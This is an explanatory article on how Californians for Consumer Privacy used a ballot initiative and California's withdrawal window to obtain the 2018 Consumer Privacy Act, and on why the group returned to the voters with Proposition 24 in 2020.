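# Californians for Consumer Privacy and the ballot initiative as leverage over legislation

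## How can a ballot initiative force a legislature to act?

Californians for Consumer Privacy is an advocacy group that campaigns for legal limits on what companies may do with Californians' personal data. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, founded it and has paid for most of its work. Rick Arney, a finance executive, and Mary Stone Ross, a former CIA analyst and House Intelligence Committee counsel, joined him on its first ballot measure, and Ross became the campaign's president. The effort began in 2016, according to Mactaggart's biography on *About CalPrivacy*, a web page of the state privacy agency (CPPA), where he is now a board member.

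The group uses the initiative statute, an ordinary state law that voters propose by petition and enact by majority vote, without the legislature or the governor. Progressive reformers gave Californians this power in 1911 so they could bypass a legislature the reformers thought private interests had captured. Mactaggart's group instead used it to pressure the legislature to act. Its strategy is to bring a measure close to the ballot, withdraw it in exchange for a law, and return to the voters if the law proves weak. It got the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) this way in 2018 and returned to the voters in 2020 with Proposition 24.

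### From petition to vote

A sponsor, legally called a proponent, first sends the text of the measure to the state Attorney General. The California Legislature's *Initiative measures* (2014), better known as SB 1253, set the current timetable. The Attorney General posts the text for 30 days of public comment, and the proponents may revise it during that time and for five days afterwards. State finance officials have 50 days to estimate what the measure would cost government. The Attorney General then issues a title and a summary of no more than 100 words, and the proponents have 180 days from then to collect signatures.

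An initiative statute needs valid signatures equal to 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor. That meant 365,880 in 2018, according to Ballotpedia's *California Consumer Personal Information Disclosure and Sale Initiative (2018)*, and Mactaggart's campaign filed 625,000 to be safe. The campaign spent $2.97 million in total, or about $4.75 per signature filed and $8.12 per signature required. Both figures overstate the price of the signatures because the total includes the campaign's other costs.

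County officials count the signatures and check a random sample. If the sample implies that the number of valid signatures exceeds 110% of the requirement, the measure passes this check. If the result is between 95% and 110%, officials check every signature, and if it is lower, the attempt fails. A measure formally qualifies for the ballot when the Secretary of State certifies it, 131 days before the election. After the campaign, it needs a simple majority of the vote to pass.

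Most initiatives never become law. In *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy*, Klaus, Singer and Baldassare (2025) count 2,152 initiatives submitted since the process began. Only 19% gathered enough signatures, and voters passed 35% of the 401 that reached the ballot, so a newly filed initiative has had roughly a one in fifteen chance of becoming law. The number of signatures required has also risen with turnout, to 546,651 for the 2026 ballot. Klaus and colleagues add that voters in doubt tend to vote no. A popular proposal with a rich sponsor should do better than average, but the low odds give an industry reason to doubt a threat until the sponsor has gathered enough signatures.

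### The withdrawal window and the amendment rule

Before 2014, a sponsor could withdraw an initiative only until filing the petition. That was too early for serious bargaining because nobody yet knew whether there were enough valid signatures. Once the counties had verified enough signatures, the Secretary of State certified the measure and it had to go to a vote. For example, Gerber recounts in *Citizens as Legislators* that an early poll found 84% support for the 1994 "Three Strikes" sentencing initiative and the legislature passed an identical law. The initiative still stayed on the ballot, and 72% of voters approved it.

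SB 1253 let proponents withdraw a filed measure at any time before it qualifies, and it delayed qualification to the 131st day before the election. Until that day, a measure with enough signatures is only "eligible", though news reports often call it "qualified". During this window, the sponsor can credibly threaten to put the measure to a vote and can still withdraw it. The length of the window varies. According to the California Secretary of State's *Proponents Withdraw Initiative to Establish New Consumer Privacy Rights* (2018), Mactaggart's measure became eligible on June 25, 2018, three days before the deadline. An initiative against plastic waste had enough signatures in July 2021 but was not due for certification until the end of June 2022.

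The law limits what a sponsor may take in exchange for withdrawing an initiative. Section 9604 of the Elections Code, which FindLaw reproduces, permits "good faith bargaining" to secure legislation on the subject of the measure. But SB 1253 made it a crime for a proponent to seek money or anything else of value for withdrawing a petition after filing it.

The exchange could also fail through betrayal or accident. The Assembly Committee on Elections' *SB 297 (Allen)* (2023), an analysis of a later reform bill, describes how legislators enacted a substitute for the plastics initiative and two of its three proponents withdrew, but the third at first did not. Because withdrawal then required every proponent's signature, one person could have sent the measure to the voters even after the substitute became law. Ross and Mactaggart each had the same power in 2018. Since January 2024, a majority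 of the proponents has been able to withdraw a measure after filing. They can also file a withdrawal that takes effect only if a named bill becomes law before the deadline. The withdrawal lapses if legislators amend the bill after the notice, so neither side has to act first and trust the other to follow.

Sponsors have used the withdrawal window increasingly often. CalMatters' *Last-minute deal-making on measures* counted nine withdrawals before 2024, with at most three in one election (2018), and five compromises in 2024. By June 2026, Ballotpedia put the total at 19, including five that year.

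Legislators and companies will make concessions to keep a measure off the ballot because of the limits on amending it once it passes. Under Article II, section 10(c) of the California Constitution, the legislature cannot amend or repeal an initiative statute without another popular vote unless the initiative permits it. The sponsor therefore decides whether legislators may change the law, by what majority and for what purposes. Proposition 24, for example, lets them strengthen privacy protection but not weaken it. Other states give sponsors less control over amendments. According to Ballotpedia's *Legislative alteration*, Alaska lawmakers can amend an initiated law at any time by simple majority. In Arizona, an amendment needs a three-quarters vote of the legislature and must further the measure's purposes.

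A law that comes out of bargaining under the threat of an initiative has no such protection. It is an ordinary statute that the next legislature can amend.

### What each side can lose

A vote requires the sponsor to run an expensive campaign that may fail. Mactaggart told the Sacramento Bee that he preferred "certainty" to a spending war with technology companies, according to Fox and Hounds Daily's *Major Online Privacy Bill Becomes Law After Whirlwind Week*. The industry must also pay for a campaign, and if it loses, its lobbyists cannot easily soften the law later. The Internet Association, a lobbying group for technology firms, disliked the 2018 bill but declined to block it because the bill stopped an "even worse" initiative. The threat of an initiative therefore gives companies a reason to accept a privacy bill they would normally lobby to kill.

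Legislators lose control of a subject when it goes to the ballot, because they cannot rewrite the initiative before the vote and may be unable to fix its mistakes if it passes. The League of Women Voters of California, which co-sponsored SB 1253, supported the 2023 reform, arguing that drafting problems too often come to light only after a measure has passed.

These stakes can lead to a bargain, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a measure is worth 100 to its sponsor, has a 60% chance of passing and needs a campaign costing 20. Going to the voters is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 to the sponsor, who should accept any bill worth more than that. Suppose also that the measure would cost the industry 100 if it passed, and that the industry would spend 30 fighting it. The industry's expected loss from a vote is 0.6 × 100 + 30 = 90, so it should accept any bill that costs it less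 than 90.

If a bill costs the industry about what it gives the sponsor, any bill worth between 40 and 90 to the sponsor leaves both better off than a vote. The width of that range, 50, equals what the two would otherwise spend on campaigning. In practice, campaign sums can be large. When Uber and California's trial lawyers agreed in 2026 to drop their rival initiatives for a compromise bill, Uber had allocated $78 million to its measure on accident lawsuits and the lawyers had raised about $77 million for theirs (CalMatters, 2026).

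The settlement each side should accept depends on the initiative's odds of passing. At the historical pass rate of 35%, the same sponsor should settle for anything above 15, and the industry should refuse any bill that costs it more than 65. If the odds were below 20%, the campaign would cost the sponsor more than it could expect to win, and the industry could ignore the threat. Money already spent on signatures does not affect this calculation because the sponsor cannot get it back, so the threat is more believable once the signatures are in.

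Suppose legislators offer a bill worth 55. The sponsor should take it unless later amendments are likely to reduce its value below the 40 expected from a vote. If the sponsor expects amendments to remove 20, the bill is worth only 35, and the sponsor should go to the voters. This conclusion depends on the amendment rule. If legislators could also remove 20 from a successful initiative, the measure would be worth 80 and a vote would be worth 0.6 × 80 − 20 = 28, so the sponsor should take the bill.

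Such a discount for later amendments is realistic. In some states the legislature may adopt a proposed initiative itself instead of sending it to the ballot, and Ballotpedia's *State legislatures approved 10 of 33 indirect initiated state statutes* (2025) describes what later happened to several of these laws. Washington's legislature approved an initiative on parents' rights in March 2024. Fourteen months later the governor signed a bill removing parents' right to advance notice of most medical services offered to their children. Michigan legislators adopted an initiative and amended it in the same session. The state's supreme court did not rule this unconstitutional until 2024, by four votes to three.

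### Whether the threat moves legislation

Political scientists have studied this bargain since well before California opened its withdrawal window. Elisabeth Gerber's standard model places policies on a line, with the median voter, whose vote decides a majority, between the legislature's preferred policy and the sponsor's. If an initiative costs the sponsor the equivalent of 10 units along the line, legislators can pass a law 5 units on their side of the median voter's position. The best measure the sponsor could get past the voters would be 5 units on the other side, a gain of 10 that would only match the cost. Legislators thus concede just enough to deter an initiative, and the cheaper an initiative is, the closer the law must come to what voters want.

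Gerber (1996), in *Legislative Response to the Threat of Popular Initiatives*, tested the idea on laws requiring parental consent for teenagers' abortions. She compared states' laws with their voters' opinions using logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. Laws that legislatures had passed in initiative states matched the median voter more closely than laws in other states, after she controlled for other differences. Wikisum's *Gerber*, a set of graduate students' reading notes and so a less reliable source than the article, adds that states with higher signature requirements had fewer such laws, as the model would suggest. The notes also say that her measure of opinion relied on only 55 to 107 respondents per state. Because the samples were so small and the study covered one issue, it gives only weak support for a general claim.

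In the same year Edward Lascher, Michael Hagen and Steven Rochlin reached the opposite result. According to Wikisum's summary of their article, *Gun behind the door*, they scored each state's public opinion and its policies from liberal to conservative and found that opinion predicted policy no better in states with initiatives. John Matsusaka, an economist at the University of Southern California, objected in 2001 that the comparison was invalid, because a stronger link between opinion and policy need not mean better representation, since a legislature can also overreact, and because a general ideology score does not show which policy voters want. The critics replied that polls on specific policies exist only for prominent issues, which is true but does not answer his objection. Monogan, Gray and Lowery (2009), in *Public Opinion, Organized Interests, and Policy Congruence*, added measures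 of interest groups to a similar model and again found little evidence that initiatives bring policy closer to opinion.

*Disentangling the Direct and Indirect Effects of the Initiative Process* (Matsusaka 2012) is the study most relevant to bargaining. It examines nine issues on which surveys had asked about a specific policy, such as the death penalty and term limits, and records whether each of the 50 states had the policy its majority preferred. Policy matched majority opinion 47% of the time in states without the initiative, 56% in initiative states where voters had approved no initiative on the issue, and 78% where they had. With controls, having the initiative available raised the chance of a match by 9 percentage points, and an approved initiative added another 26.

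Matsusaka concluded that the threat of an initiative has a real effect, but that winning at the ballot has an effect several times larger. That ranking is less certain than the finding that initiatives have an effect overall, because the gap between the two estimates narrowly missed statistical significance and the evidence for the larger one relied heavily on term limits. A sponsor who forces a vote and loses may also end up worse off than one who never tried. Where voters had rejected a conservative initiative, Matsusaka found that the state was 21 percentage points more likely to have the liberal policy than a state without initiatives, though he had few such cases.

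These studies use data from before SB 1253 to compare states in which anyone might propose an initiative, and most such threats are remote. None of the studies examined a sponsor with verified signatures and a deadline. The threat in a withdrawal window is far more concrete, so the average of 9 points probably understates its effect. The deals of 2018, 2024 and 2026 are better evidence that legislators respond to a specific threat, although the number of deals doesn't show how much each sponsor gained.

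The threat of an initiative can also lead legislators to satisfy its sponsor at the public's expense. In a model by Matsusaka and Nolan McCarty, legislators who are unsure what voters think may appease a group with extreme views and move policy away from the majority. Few people can make such a threat. Gerber argued that pressure through initiatives mostly adds to the power of groups that already have money or electoral support. Mactaggart was new to privacy politics, but he had money, and he supplied $3 million of the $3.05 million his 2018 committee raised.

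## How did the 2018 threat produce the California Consumer Privacy Act?

Mactaggart dates his interest in privacy to a dinner party in the hills above Oakland. A Google engineer there told him that people would "flip out" if they knew what the company had on them, as Confessore recounts in *The Unlikely Activists Who Took On Silicon Valley — and Won* (2018). He and Arney came up with a ballot initiative during walks in their neighborhood, according to the online magazine Jezebel, and Ross joined them after meeting Mactaggart in March 2016. Ross did most of the early drafting. Chris Hoofnagle, a privacy law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, advised the group, and the technologist Ashkan Soltani helped edit a second draft.

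Ross and Mactaggart's measure would have given consumers the right to learn what personal information a business collected about them and who received it, and to stop the business from selling it. They filed a first version on September 1, 2017, and a second on October 12, according to Ballotpedia. They collected signatures only for the second version, starting after December 18, and submitted them on May 3, 2018.

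Mactaggart paid for nearly all of this because the group failed to attract other large donors. He had spent $1.7 million by the spring, according to CalMatters' *Facebook—Even as it Apologizes for Scandal—Funds Campaign*. By June 28 he had disclosed $3 million, including $300,000 in kind. CapRadio put his total at nearly $3.5 million, more than the committee had raised from all donors. The higher figure may include costs he paid outside the committee or reported later, but the $3 million figure is better documented.

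The California Chamber of Commerce sponsored the opposing committee, which raised $2.15 million and spent $1.28 million. Google, AT&T, Comcast and Verizon each gave $200,000, as did Facebook on February 27. In March, news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users through a quiz app that about 270,000 people had used. Facebook announced on April 11 that it would give the opposition no more money.

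The scandal made the initiative more likely to pass and more embarrassing to fight. California requires campaign advertisements to list their largest donors, and Google and Amazon did not want their names on attacks on privacy rights, according to The Intercept's *Google and Facebook Are Quietly Fighting California's Privacy Rights Initiative, Emails Reveal* (2018). Facebook kept its promise about money, but its lobbyist still joined the opposition's strategy calls.

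### How the bargaining ran

Senator Bob Hertzberg and Assemblymember Ed Chau, both Democrats, led the negotiations for the legislature. Chau headed the Assembly's privacy committee. Hertzberg objected most to the initiative's amendment clause, which required a 70% vote of both houses for later changes. He told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that he and Chau took the initiative's text to interested parties and asked what they would change, what they could accept and what would make them leave the talks.

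Mactaggart did not want to negotiate "with a whole bunch of tech companies", so he dealt only with legislators. They sent him a draft, and he and his attorney marked the changes they would accept and sent it back. Companies could therefore win a concession only if legislators asked for it and Mactaggart agreed.

Hertzberg, Chau and Mactaggart announced a tentative deal on June 21. They put it into AB 375, Chau's stalled privacy bill from the year before. Governor Jerry Brown and the legislature's leaders reportedly agreed to consider it within a week. *CA Legislative Compromise to Sweeping Data Privacy Ballot Initiative Takes Major Step* (2018), a client alert from the law firm Manatt, explains that a bill had to be public for 72 hours before the legislature could act on it, and that the deadline for withdrawing the initiative was June 28.

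On Sunday, June 24, with only a few days left, Andrea Deveau, a lobbyist for the trade group TechNet, circulated a list of the changes the companies still wanted. They wanted to rewrite the definition of personal information, change the conditions for consumer lawsuits, preserve arbitration clauses and remove the requirement to put an opt-out button on their homepages. Deveau also told the lobbyists to assume the initiative would go to the ballot and to find out how much their clients would pay for a campaign.

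Legislators published the final text the next day. Any substantial change after that would have restarted the 72-hour clock and made the bill miss the deadline, so everyone had to accept or reject it as written. The enacted law, reproduced in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2018), keeps the homepage link and a broad definition of personal information. It also voids contract terms that waive a consumer's right to a remedy or "means of enforcement". The companies gained most from the limit on lawsuits, which the June 25 text allowed only over data breaches.

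The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 5–0 on June 26, although senators acknowledged it would need changes if it became law, according to Bollag's *California lawmakers advance last-minute data privacy bill* (2018). On June 28 the Senate passed it 36–0 and the Assembly 69–0, Capitol Weekly reported in *Brown signs data privacy bill; ballot fight avoided*. The official record in LegiScan's *CA AB375* (2018) gives the Assembly vote as 73–0, probably because four members added their votes after the roll call. Brown signed the bill that afternoon, and the proponents withdrew the initiative.

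Business groups complained that the legislature had rushed the law through in days. Hoofnagle dismissed this as a complaint from Washington lawyers "who didn't pay attention" and resented being left out of the negotiations. He thought many of them had no authority to negotiate terms and only repeated arguments against regulation, whereas a company's own lawyers and technologists could bargain. Hertzberg agreed that the drafting and negotiation had taken months.

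But Mactaggart said at the signing that a month earlier he had believed the ballot was the only way to get a law, according to IAPP's report. Talks may have gone on for months before he expected them to succeed. The law's wording also shows signs of haste. It refers to sections 1798.106 and 1798.109 of the Civil Code, which the enacted law does not contain. The references are probably left over from an earlier draft. Hoofnagle was right that the law's main ideas had been developed over a long time, but the public had only a week to read the compromise and three days to read its final form.

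### What the initiative became

The table compares the initiative's main terms with those of AB 375. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2017-039* (2017) summarized the initiative for voters.

| Provision | Initiative | AB 375 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses covered | Revenue of at least $50 million, sales of data on 100,000 people or devices a year, or half of revenue from selling data | Revenue above $25 million, data on 50,000 people, households or devices a year, or half of revenue from selling data |
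| Private right of action | Any violation, without proof of harm: at least $1,000, with statutory damages of up to $3,000 if willful | Data breaches caused by inadequate security: $100 to $750 per person per incident, or actual damages if greater |
| Meaning of "sale" | Includes sharing data for a third party's commercial purposes | Transfer for "monetary or other valuable consideration" |
| Charging more to people who opt out | Prohibited | Allowed if the difference reflects the value of their data |
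| Deletion of data | No right | Right to request it, with nine exceptions |
| Public enforcement | Attorney General and local prosecutors, with a role for whistleblowers | Attorney General, after 30 days for the business to fix the violation |
| Later amendment | 70% vote of both houses | Simple majority |

The group gained some protections in the exchange, since AB 375 covered smaller companies than the initiative did and added the right to have data deleted.

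The group's main concession was to limit the private right of action. Mactaggart recalled that nearly everyone he met from industry said they could accept most of the initiative but hated that part. The group agreed to allow lawsuits only over data breaches, on condition that the Attorney General would enforce the rest of the law strictly and have the money to do so.

Suppose a company sold data on a million Californians who had opted out, and each sale was one violation. Under the initiative, those people could have claimed at least $1 billion between them. Under AB 375, only the Attorney General could sue. The penalty could reach $7,500 for each intentional violation, or $7.5 billion in this case, but only if the company failed to fix the problem within 30 days of a warning. Consumers could sue after a data breach, but even then the law allowed the Attorney General to stop the lawsuit.

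Ross thought the new definition of a sale was just as damaging, because most companies share personal data without selling it in the ordinary sense. The phrase "other valuable consideration" covers some of these exchanges, since a company that trades data for a service receives something of value. But it is debatable whether the phrase covers transfers with no obvious payment, which the initiative's wording would have covered.

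AB 375 also has an exception for service providers, meaning contractors that process data on a company's behalf. Giving them data does not count as a sale if the company has told consumers about it, the contractor needs the data for a permitted business purpose such as advertising or analytics, and the contract forbids other uses. A retailer could therefore keep sending a customer's data to its advertising contractor after the customer had opted out, as long as the contractor used it only for the retailer.

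The amendment clause affected how easily legislators could change every other term. Amending the initiative would have required 70% of each chamber, or 56 of 80 votes in the Assembly and 28 of 40 in the Senate, compared with 41 and 21 to amend AB 375. Hoofnagle put the initiative's threshold at two-thirds, which is still well above a simple majority. Sarah Boot, the Chamber of Commerce's lobbyist, told the Judiciary Committee that AB 375 was "deeply flawed" but the initiative was worse, because legislators would be "virtually unable to amend the law".

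### The founders' disagreement

Ross, Mactaggart and Arney had agreed early on to accept a law from the legislature if it gave them 90% of what they wanted. Their bylaws required the third to sign a withdrawal if the other two supported it. Ross opposed withdrawal during a heated phone call in late June and lost two to one. She could have blocked it by refusing to sign, but she honored the bylaws.

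Mactaggart told IAPP that summer that he preferred AB 375 to his own initiative. He thought legislation suited a fast-moving field better, because legislators could revise it. He did not consider the law weaker, and he was not "heartbroken" over the private right of action, which he saw as only one means of enforcement. He cared more that the state no longer had to prove that a privacy violation had caused damage. He called the chance that legislators might weaken the law "a risk I was willing to live with," and he expected privacy advocates to protest and the Democratic majority to help block the worst changes.

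Ross was glad that something had passed, but she thought AB 375 fell well short of the initiative and worried about its vague wording. She also expected rich and powerful companies to keep lobbying until the law took effect in 2020. During the negotiations, "we had the hammer of the initiative," she said. "But now that hammer isn't there." Still, she said she would use the initiative process all over again. She argued that the usual lobbying did not work on the three of them because they wanted no campaign money from the companies.

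Mactaggart and Ross's partnership ended badly. According to Jezebel, Mactaggart emailed Ross three days after the bill passed to say that the campaign was over and her account would close that Friday, but she was locked out the next morning. Mactaggart described her as a paid employee who had worked on his idea. He defended the settlement as the kind of compromise he had spent 25 years making in business.

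They disagreed mainly about what legislators would do once the threat was gone, and Ross soon had evidence for her view. At the signing, Chau named the private right of action as the first matter for possible revision and made "no promises" about the outcome. Meyer (2018) reported in *Fortune* that the industry was preparing within days to change the law. On August 6, more than 30 industry groups asked Senator Bill Dodd, one of the bill's authors, for immediate and significant "clean up".

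Mactaggart also had good reason to expect advocates to push back. On the night of the signing, Nicole Ozer of the American Civil Liberties Union of California, whom he had just thanked for her help, said the law "utterly fails" to give the public the protection it had demanded and called on legislators to strengthen it the following year. Neither forecast was fully tested in 2018, because the first amendments, which legislators published in late August, were technical.

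### Did the threat cause the law?

The best evidence is the history of AB 375. In 2017 it was a narrower bill that would have required internet providers to get customers' permission before using or selling their data. The Assembly passed an early version 77–0 in May, but Chau amended the bill repeatedly afterward, so the vote is weak evidence of support for the version that companies fought. That version passed two Senate committees, then stalled in the Rules Committee.

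The committee's chair, Senate leader Kevin de León, could have sent the bill to a vote, but his spokesman cited complex questions of federal policy. The Los Angeles Times' *Time is running out for California Internet privacy bill hated by industry* (2017) pointed out that AT&T, which was lobbying hard against the bill, was de León's largest corporate donor. On September 15 senators voted 24–11 to take the bill out of committee, but the next day another senator had it moved to the inactive file, and it never reached a final vote. The bill failed even though 80% of voters supported its goal, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that blamed lobbying by telecommunications and internet companies.

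AB 375 stalled until June 21, 2018, when legislators revived it with new text that covered businesses of every kind. It became law within a week, even though a broader bill would be expected to meet more resistance than the version that had failed.

Other things had changed besides the initiative. The Senate had a new leader, Toni Atkins, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal had made privacy a national issue. AB 375 mentions the scandal in its opening findings. But the bill stayed in the inactive file for three months after the scandal broke and moved only when the withdrawal deadline was a week away. The scandal probably helped mainly by making the initiative a more serious threat. By its own terms, the enacted law would take effect only if the proponents withdrew initiative 17-0039.

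The unanimous votes are much weaker evidence of what legislators thought of the law. Assembly rules would have delayed the final vote until June 30, two days after the deadline. Members waived those rules by 54 votes to 22, and minutes later nobody voted against the bill. Only seven members did not vote, so at least 15 of the 22 who opposed the waiver then voted for the bill. Hoofnagle attributed this support to members' willingness to follow their leaders and to the promise of later amendments, which let them vote yes while saying that the law needed fixing. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who voted for the bill, argued that legislators could balance privacy and commerce better than an initiative could.

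People on opposite sides agreed that the legislature passed the law because of the initiative. Mactaggart, who had an interest in taking credit, said the legislature "never would have done it" without the initiative. CalChamber Alert's *Closer Look at Privacy Law* (2018), a Chamber of Commerce publication, complained that the legislature had rushed the bill through to avoid "an even worse ballot initiative". Hannah-Beth Jackson, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, called the decision a "Hobson's choice" between a ballot fight that might cost $100 million and no privacy law at all. She conceded that the legislature had forced the issue by failing to pass major privacy legislation. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that backed the compromise, said the initiative had "provided the leverage".

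A commentary in Wired disputed the story that activists had defeated Silicon Valley, arguing that Google and Facebook had shaped the law to suit themselves. The loss of the private right of action supports part of that argument. But the companies spent those last days trying to soften the bill further, and their trade groups told senators they deeply opposed even the compromise. The threat explains why California passed a broad privacy law in June 2018, and the companies' influence helps explain why it was weaker than the initiative. Without the threat, California might still have passed a privacy law eventually, since EFF had planned to revive the broadband bill in 2018, but that bill would have covered only internet providers.

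## Why did the group go back to the voters in 2020, and have the protections held?

Mactaggart announced a second initiative in September 2019, about three months before the CCPA took effect. He said his intention this time "is to go to the ballot", according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 24, Consumer Personal Information Law and Agency Initiative (2020)*. He still called the 2018 law a "great baseline", but he had found gaps in it.

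Mactaggart thought the CCPA's worst flaw was its exception for service providers, which let the online advertising business carry on almost as before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *With Prop. 24, California is trying to rewrite the rules of online*. The law let people stop the sale of their data but had no safeguards on sharing it, and companies took advantage of the ambiguity. Mactaggart also thought the Attorney General's office was too small to police all this.

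Companies also spent 2019 backing bills to weaken the law. One, AB 873, would have narrowed the definition of personal information but died in a Senate committee. Legislators did pass temporary exemptions for data about employees and about people dealing with a company on behalf of another business. The findings in *The California Privacy Rights Act of 2020* (2020), the text of the new initiative, state only that the legislature "considered" bills that would have significantly weakened the CCPA. The events of 2019 were stronger evidence of the companies' persistence than of legislators' willingness to give in to them.

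A new bill could have closed the gaps, but later legislatures could have reopened them. Mactaggart wanted to make sure "they can't undo the act", and only a measure approved by voters could give him that assurance. Legislators therefore had nothing comparable to offer him in exchange for withdrawing the initiative.

Hertzberg had led the talks that kept the first initiative off the ballot, but he helped Mactaggart draft the second. "There is no reason to negotiate," he said. In the official voter guide, which includes the California Secretary of State's *Argument in Favor of Proposition 24* (2020), he wrote that he had seen many attempts to weaken the state's privacy laws.

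The campaign also had little time to bargain after its signatures were verified. It submitted 930,983 signatures on May 4, 2020, and the counties' deadline for checking a sample fell one day too late for the November ballot. The campaign sued, and a judge ordered the counties to finish by June 25. On June 24, state officials projected that 77.54% of the signatures, or about 722,000, were valid, which was 116% of the number required. Mactaggart could withdraw the measure until it qualified on June 25, so he had only about a day left to do so once he knew he had enough signatures.

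### What Proposition 24 changed

Proposition 24 let consumers stop companies from sharing their data for targeted advertising, correct inaccurate data, and limit the use of sensitive information such as health data and precise location. It tripled the maximum fine for violations involving children under 16 and ended the 30-day period in which a business could fix a violation and avoid a penalty.

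The measure also narrowed the CCPA in places. For businesses covered only because of how much data they handled, it raised the threshold from 50,000 consumers, households or devices to 100,000 consumers or households. It extended the exemptions for employee and business-contact data, which would have expired in January 2021, to January 2023.

Mactaggart left out a broad private right of action because he felt bound by the 2018 settlement. "I figure we had a deal," he told the Los Angeles Times, though he conceded this might be naive. He also kept the CCPA's opt-out system, under which companies may sell data until a consumer objects. He feared courts would strike down a requirement to ask permission first, as the US Supreme Court had done with a Vermont law in 2011.

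To strengthen enforcement, the measure created a new regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, now known as CalPrivacy. The agency took over rulemaking from the Attorney General and can audit and fine companies. The governor appoints two of its five board members, including the chair, and the Attorney General, the Senate Rules Committee and the Assembly speaker appoint one each. The legislature must give the agency $10 million every year. Without that guarantee, legislators could have weakened the law by cutting the agency's budget. But $10 million is only about 25 cents per Californian, and EFF argued that no agency would have the resources to pursue every violation.

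### How the amendment clause works

Greenberg Traurig's *Sec. 25. Amendment* reproduces the clause. Like any bill, an amendment needs a simple majority in both houses and the governor's signature. It must also be "consistent with and further the purpose and intent" of the act, as set out in section 3. An amendment that fails this test is invalid, however many legislators vote for it.

The clause covers every provision that Proposition 24 amended or reenacted, even where the wording stayed the same, so it gave the reenacted parts of the 2018 law a protection they had lacked. It also voided any conflicting law passed after January 1, 2020, so legislators could not weaken the CCPA during the campaign.

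Mactaggart's first initiative would have required a 70% vote for any change. That would have made the law hard to strengthen as well as to weaken, and it would not have stopped a weakening bill with broad support. Support that broad was possible, since AB 375 had passed with no votes against it. The 2020 clause makes the law easy to strengthen and is meant to prevent any weakening.

David Carrillo, who directs the California Constitution Center at Berkeley Law, called this a "one-way ratchet". In a statement that Californians for Consumer Privacy published as *Constitutional Expert Confirms that Future Amendments Can Only be Made in Furtherance*, he wrote that legislators could add an opt-in system or a wider private right of action but could not reduce protection. The campaign had an interest in publicizing this reading, but the text largely supports it, since Section 3 begins by giving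 the act's purpose as to further protect consumers' rights.

Ross objected that section 3 then lists 23 guiding principles, some favorable to business, and that companies could use them in lawsuits. One principle calls for "attention to the impact on business and innovation", and another says the law should help businesses comply. The Bakersfield Californian's editorial board also found the language on amendments vague.

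Her objection applies to strengthening amendments as well as weakening ones. If legislators banned the sale of health data, a data broker could argue that the ban conflicts with the principle that consumers should be able to "knowingly and freely negotiate" over the use of their information. The broker would probably lose, since the ban plainly protects privacy, but the lawsuit could still delay the ban. A company could also defend a weaker disclosure rule by arguing that it helps with compliance, but this would be difficult because, under the two principles that deal most directly with amendments, amendments must not "compromise or weaken consumer privacy".

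*Amwest Surety Insurance Co. v. Wilson* (1995) suggests how courts might decide. California legislators had exempted one type of insurer from the rate controls in a 1988 insurance initiative, which they could amend only to further its purposes. The California Supreme Court said it would uphold an amendment if any reasonable reading showed that it furthered those purposes, but it still struck down the exemption. Under that test, Carrillo is probably right about an amendment that openly removes a protection. But the test favors the legislature, so a small concession to business might survive if legislators could tie it to one of the 23 principles.

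### The campaign

By the end of the 2020 campaign, supporters had raised $6.55 million, $6.5 million of it from Mactaggart, while the opposing committees had reported $34,440 in contributions. Collecting the signatures alone had cost $4.37 million.

Large technology companies stayed almost silent. CalMatters reported that the Chamber of Commerce and the Internet Association testified against the measure at a legislative hearing, but took no formal position once it was on the ballot and spent nothing on the campaign. Ross, who led the opposition, had hoped for the industry's money and took its absence as a sign that the companies had got what they wanted in private talks with Mactaggart. An advertising trade group attributed the lack of spending to the pandemic, which had left its members short of money. CalMatters suggested that companies had learned from the criticism of Facebook in 2018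 that fighting privacy looked bad.

These explanations are compatible, and the missing private right of action probably mattered too. Companies had objected to that part of the 2018 initiative most, and without it they had less reason to pay for a campaign against the 2020 measure. Their silence is therefore poor evidence that they secretly liked it.

Privacy groups split over Proposition 24. The ACLU of Northern California opposed it as "overall a step backward", mainly because it kept the opt-out system and let companies charge people more for privacy. The ACLU objected especially to new wording that protected loyalty programs, which give customers discounts in exchange for data about their shopping. Mactaggart replied that the CCPA already allowed such programs and that the price difference could not exceed the value of the data. Consumer Watchdog, Common Sense Media and Hoofnagle supported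 the measure.

EFF took no position, calling the measure "a mixed bag of partial steps backwards and forwards". It welcomed the new limits on sharing but criticized a rule under which whether data collection was excessive depended on the company's stated purposes instead of the consumer's expectations. It also warned that a business could post a "Do Not Sell" link instead of honoring a browser's automatic opt-out signal.

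CalPrivacy's regulations have since addressed much of both complaints. They require businesses to treat browser signals as valid opt-out requests, and they limit uses of data to what a consumer would reasonably expect, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's letter to Congress, *H.R. 8413, The SECURE Data Act* (2026). On these points, the measure has worked better than its critics feared.

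Several newspapers argued that voters could not judge 52 pages of technical law. The San Francisco Chronicle objected that the group had written it behind the scenes with input from the companies it would regulate, and the Press Democrat advised returning to the legislature first. The first complaint is fair, since few voters can have read the text. But in 2018 the legislature gave the public only three days with the final wording of AB 375, while Proposition 24 was public for about a year. The more serious difference is that legislators could not correct the initiative before the vote.

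Voters approved it on November 3, 2020, by 9,384,625 votes to 7,305,431, or 56.23%.

### What legislators have done since

The table lists the main attempts to amend the law. The *California Privacy AI Legislation Tracker* records the 2024 bill, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) covers the 2026 bills.

| Year | Bill | What it would do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AB 2871, AB 2891, SB 1454, AB 1102 | Extend the exemptions for employee or business-contact data | Failed |
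| 2024 | AB 3286 | Make CalPrivacy regularly adjust the law's monetary thresholds | Signed |
| 2025 | AB 566 | Make browsers offer an opt-out signal from January 2027 | Signed |
| 2026 | SB 923 | Extend the right to deletion to data a business obtained from other sources | Signed |
| 2026 | AB 1542 | Ban the sale or sharing of sensitive personal information | Vetoed |

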